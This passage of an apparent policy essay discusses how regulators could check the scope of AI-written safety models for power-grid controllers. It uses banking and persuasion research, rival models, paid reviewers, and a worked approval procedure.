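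The bias may also depend on the rule. According to *Rational blinders*, a paper about banks' internal risk models, tighter capital requirements on their own can lead more banks to adopt optimistic models. A grid company that has to model intrusion may similarly put less work into modelling whatever the minimum doesn't mention.

Scope also has several dimensions, including events, actors, places and time. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a principal can gain by linking decisions, so that an agent who wants more latitude in one dimension accepts less in another. McGovern and colleagues find no gain from linking when preferences are similar in every dimension and the principal knows nothing about how the circumstances of each decision are related. For safety models, a separate minimum for each dimension seems wiser. If a company could trade one dimension for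 another, it might leave out the attacker in exchange for modelling ten years of equipment faults, much as the output floor lets a bank offset one portfolio against another.

### How closely to watch the modeller

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) shows why letting a regulator see all of a firm's internal models can backfire. In the paper's example, a bank owes $1 and wants to invest $1 in a risky project, and four situations are equally likely.

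| Situation | Project's expected profit | Shareholders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of success | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 40% chance, bank's other assets worth little | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 40% chance, other assets worth more | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 80% chance of success | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Shareholders gain in the second situation because the bank's lenders would bear most of the loss. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in the fourth situation.

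The bank can build a detailed model that identifies which of the four situations holds, or a crude one that detects only the first. If the regulator sees everything, the bank builds only the crude model. The regulator approves the project whenever the crude model rules out the first situation, since the other three are profitable on average. The bank then invests in all three, and its expected profit is $0.05. If the regulator agrees to see only the crude model, the bank also builds the detailed one for its own use and avoids investing in the third situation, which doubles its expected profit to $0.10.

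If the bank instead owes only $0.80, it gains enough from the detailed model to build it even under full monitoring, so the regulator should look at everything. In general, Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring is best when the firm's private gain from information is either high or low, and that lighter monitoring can be better in between.

By the same logic, a grid company that must hand over every internal study may decide not to study intrusion. But Leitner and Yilmaz assume that the regulator can't order the bank to build a particular model. Under a required minimum, the regulator does order the company to model certain risks, so the problem remains only for the others. The regulator would also have to keep its promise not to look, which would be hard to defend after a blackout.

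### Persuading a regulator by choice of model

A modeller can also mislead a regulator who has all the data. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who starts with no view about the entrepreneur's chance of success, and thinks it has stayed constant, would put the next company's chance at 57%. If the entrepreneur persuades the investor that the chance changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, the forecast rises to 80%.

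If the chance was constant, the entrepreneur's account is false, but it still fits the record better. It gives the exact sequence of two failures and three successes a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% for the true account, so an investor who trusts whichever explanation fits best will believe the false one.

The entrepreneur has moved a boundary in time, and a company could do the same with its safety record. If a grid had two bad years followed by three good ones, the company could argue that new software made the bad years irrelevant. That might be true, but a good fit is weak evidence for it, because the company picked the dividing line after seeing the results. More data doesn't necessarily help, since a longer record has more places to draw the line.

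Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience can't think of explanations itself and doesn't allow for how many the persuader could have tried. A regulator can do both. It can require the company to state the model's scope before anyone calculates the risk, as some researchers register their hypotheses before an experiment. A company that already knows its system well could still guess which scope will favour it.

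### A written reason for every exclusion

ISO 14044 already requires analysts to explain their omissions, and UL 4600 requires a manufacturer to explain why it sets aside an optional prompt. In a safety model, a useful entry for each exclusion would include an upper limit on the omitted risk and an observation that would prove the reason for the exclusion wrong. Zou points out that a system's operating assumptions are often outside the world model, and that its limits may mean different things in the simulator, the monitoring software and the safety case. All three should therefore use the same list of exclusions.

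The regulator also needs to add up the excluded risks, because a rule that drops each negligible risk separately could leave out a total larger than the margin. The grid company's three accepted routes left a margin of 0.00001 a year. If the company leaves out 20 other routes, each with a risk of at most 0.000001 a year, their combined risk could be as high as 0.00002, twice the margin.

Written reasons don't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and there can be too many for a reviewer to read. A language model could produce a fluent reason for each of 1,000 exclusions, and a person would need about 167 hours to read them at ten minutes each. If 5% of the reasons are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one bad reason. If only one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance falls to 5%. A reviewer who reads only a sample is therefore much more likely to catch carelessness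 than a single deliberate omission.

### Rival models

If independent authors model the same system, a regulator can compare their lists to estimate roughly how many routes to harm they all missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one author finds 20 routes and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second author found half of the first author's routes, so the second author's 15 routes are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the authors have found 25, so about five are still missing.

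This estimate works only if the authors' omissions are unrelated. Suppose there are really 40 routes and neither author can recognise ten of them. They could produce the same lists from the other 30, and the estimate would still be 30. Two AI systems from different companies may well have this problem, because they learned from many of the same documents. If no published source mentions the old relay in the eastern substation, ten AI systems could all miss it. At least one rival author should therefore be someone who has worked on the equipment.

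A regulator with rival models would do better to collect the dangers from all of them and make the company deal with each one than to pick the most convincing model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes persuaders towards explanations that fit past data too closely. Even someone who wants the audience to reach the right conclusion may do better with an overfitted explanation, because a rival could beat a less closely fitted one. Picking the most convincing model would encourage this. Collecting all the dangers can become rigid, however, since even far-fetched ones take some work to dismiss.

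### Paying reviewers to find omissions

Paying reviewers for each confirmed omission gives them a reason to keep looking after the first few hours, which a fixed fee does little to provide. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In some programming contests, competitors who tried to break one another's programs exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed.

Rewards also direct effort to the omissions that are easiest to find. If a thorough search for a rare route costs a reviewer $20,000 in time and has a 5% chance of success, the reward would have to exceed $400,000 to make the search worthwhile. If the regulator pays $5,000 per omission, reviewers will submit many small ones and ignore the rare route. The regulator could instead scale the reward to the amount of risk omitted and pay a basic fee for a documented search that finds nothing.

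A regulator can test its reviewers by secretly deleting some known routes from the model before they see it. If it deletes ten and a reviewer finds seven, the reviewer's success rate is about 70%. If she also finds seven genuine omissions, about three probably remain. That estimate is too low if the deleted routes were easier to spot than the genuine omissions, which seems likely because somebody had already thought of the deleted ones.

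Rewards could also reduce the modeller's bias if the company has to pay them, because a narrow model would then cost it more. In the delegation calculation, reducing the bias from 0.3 to 0.2 (and the minimum with it) cuts the average loss from 0.054 to 0.029. But Leitner and Yilmaz's warning also applies here, since the company may commission fewer internal studies if reviewers can earn money from them.

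### Revision after incidents

A regulator can require the company to widen its model after an accident reveals a missing route. But someone may have to be harmed first, and serious failures are too rare for the regulator to learn much from them. If 100 grids each have an intrusion risk of 0.0002 a year, there will be about one serious failure every 50 years across all of them.

Near misses happen far more often than blackouts. If an attacker has a 1-in-50 chance each year of obtaining a working password for a grid, as assumed earlier, 100 grids would have about two such thefts a year. A regulator who learned of each theft could add intrusion to every company's model decades before the first blackout.

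This depends on companies reporting events that did no harm and might lose them their approval. It also requires the regulator to pass the warning on, which the NRC failed to do after Davis-Besse. People also tend to prepare for the last accident. For example, after an intrusion through a stolen password, a company might model passwords in great detail and overlook an attack through a supplier.

### One AI-written model, from submission to verdict

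In this invented case, the grid company uses an AI system to write the world model for its controller. The limit is still 0.0001 serious failures a year.

1. The regulator publishes the minimum scope. It covers equipment overload, faulty updates, operator error and intrusion, over a full year and including damage to neighbouring regions.
2. The company's AI writes down the model's scope and its exclusions before calculating any risk. The company's engineers check and sign both lists.
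3. The regulator gives the system's technical documents, but not the company's lists, to two AI systems from other developers and to a team of grid engineers. Each produces its own list of dangers. The regulator also asks a fresh copy of the company's AI which dangers it knows of, without telling it about the application.
4. The regulator's staff merge the lists. For each danger, the company must either add it to the model or put an upper limit on its risk.
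5. Paid reviewers look for further omissions, in a copy from which the regulator has deleted some known routes.
6. Human experts audit the finished model. The verifier then calculates the total risk, and the regulator adds an allowance for everything left out.
7. The regulator approves or rejects the controller. An approval lasts two years, and ends early if an incident or a failed check disproves one of the reasons for an exclusion.

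The calculated risk could change along the way as follows:

| What happens | Calculated risk per year |
|---|---|
| The company's AI models three routes in a first draft | 0.00009 |
| The company adds intrusion, as the minimum requires | 0.00029 |
| It redesigns the controller so that a person must confirm any command to open several breakers | 0.000074 |
| A rival list includes solar storms, and the company adds them | 0.000084 |
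| A reviewer finds a maintenance laptop that can open breakers without confirmation | 0.000114 |
| The company removes the laptop's access | 0.000085 |
| The regulator adds an allowance for the remaining exclusions | 0.00009 |

The final figure is the same as in the first draft, but the first draft left out a risk of 0.0002 from intrusion. The company has since made the controller much safer, and the figure now covers more of the ways the controller could fail.

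Some of these steps are close to existing practice. Regulators already set minimum scopes, reactor analysts put upper limits on the risks they leave out, and Part 53 requires reactor owners to update their risk analyses. There is much less evidence for the other steps. We can't tell from the experience of banks, carmakers and reactor operators how often AI systems from different developers miss the same dangers, or whether paid reviewers would find the important omissions in a world model. The run-time checks that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would help with the last step, but the audit in step 6 may be harder because people would have to understand a model that an AI could make any length.

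Regulators can't use the fresh-copy check in step 3 on human modellers, because an engineer who was asked the same question again would remember the application. If the copy lists intrusion and the company's submission doesn't, the regulator knows to ask about it. But if training has led the AI to overlook certain dangers, every copy will overlook them.

An agency could test the procedure on a system with known failures and count how many each step uncovers. It would need a system whose accident reports have never been published. Three Mile Island would be a poor choice, because every current AI's training data includes accounts of the stuck valve.
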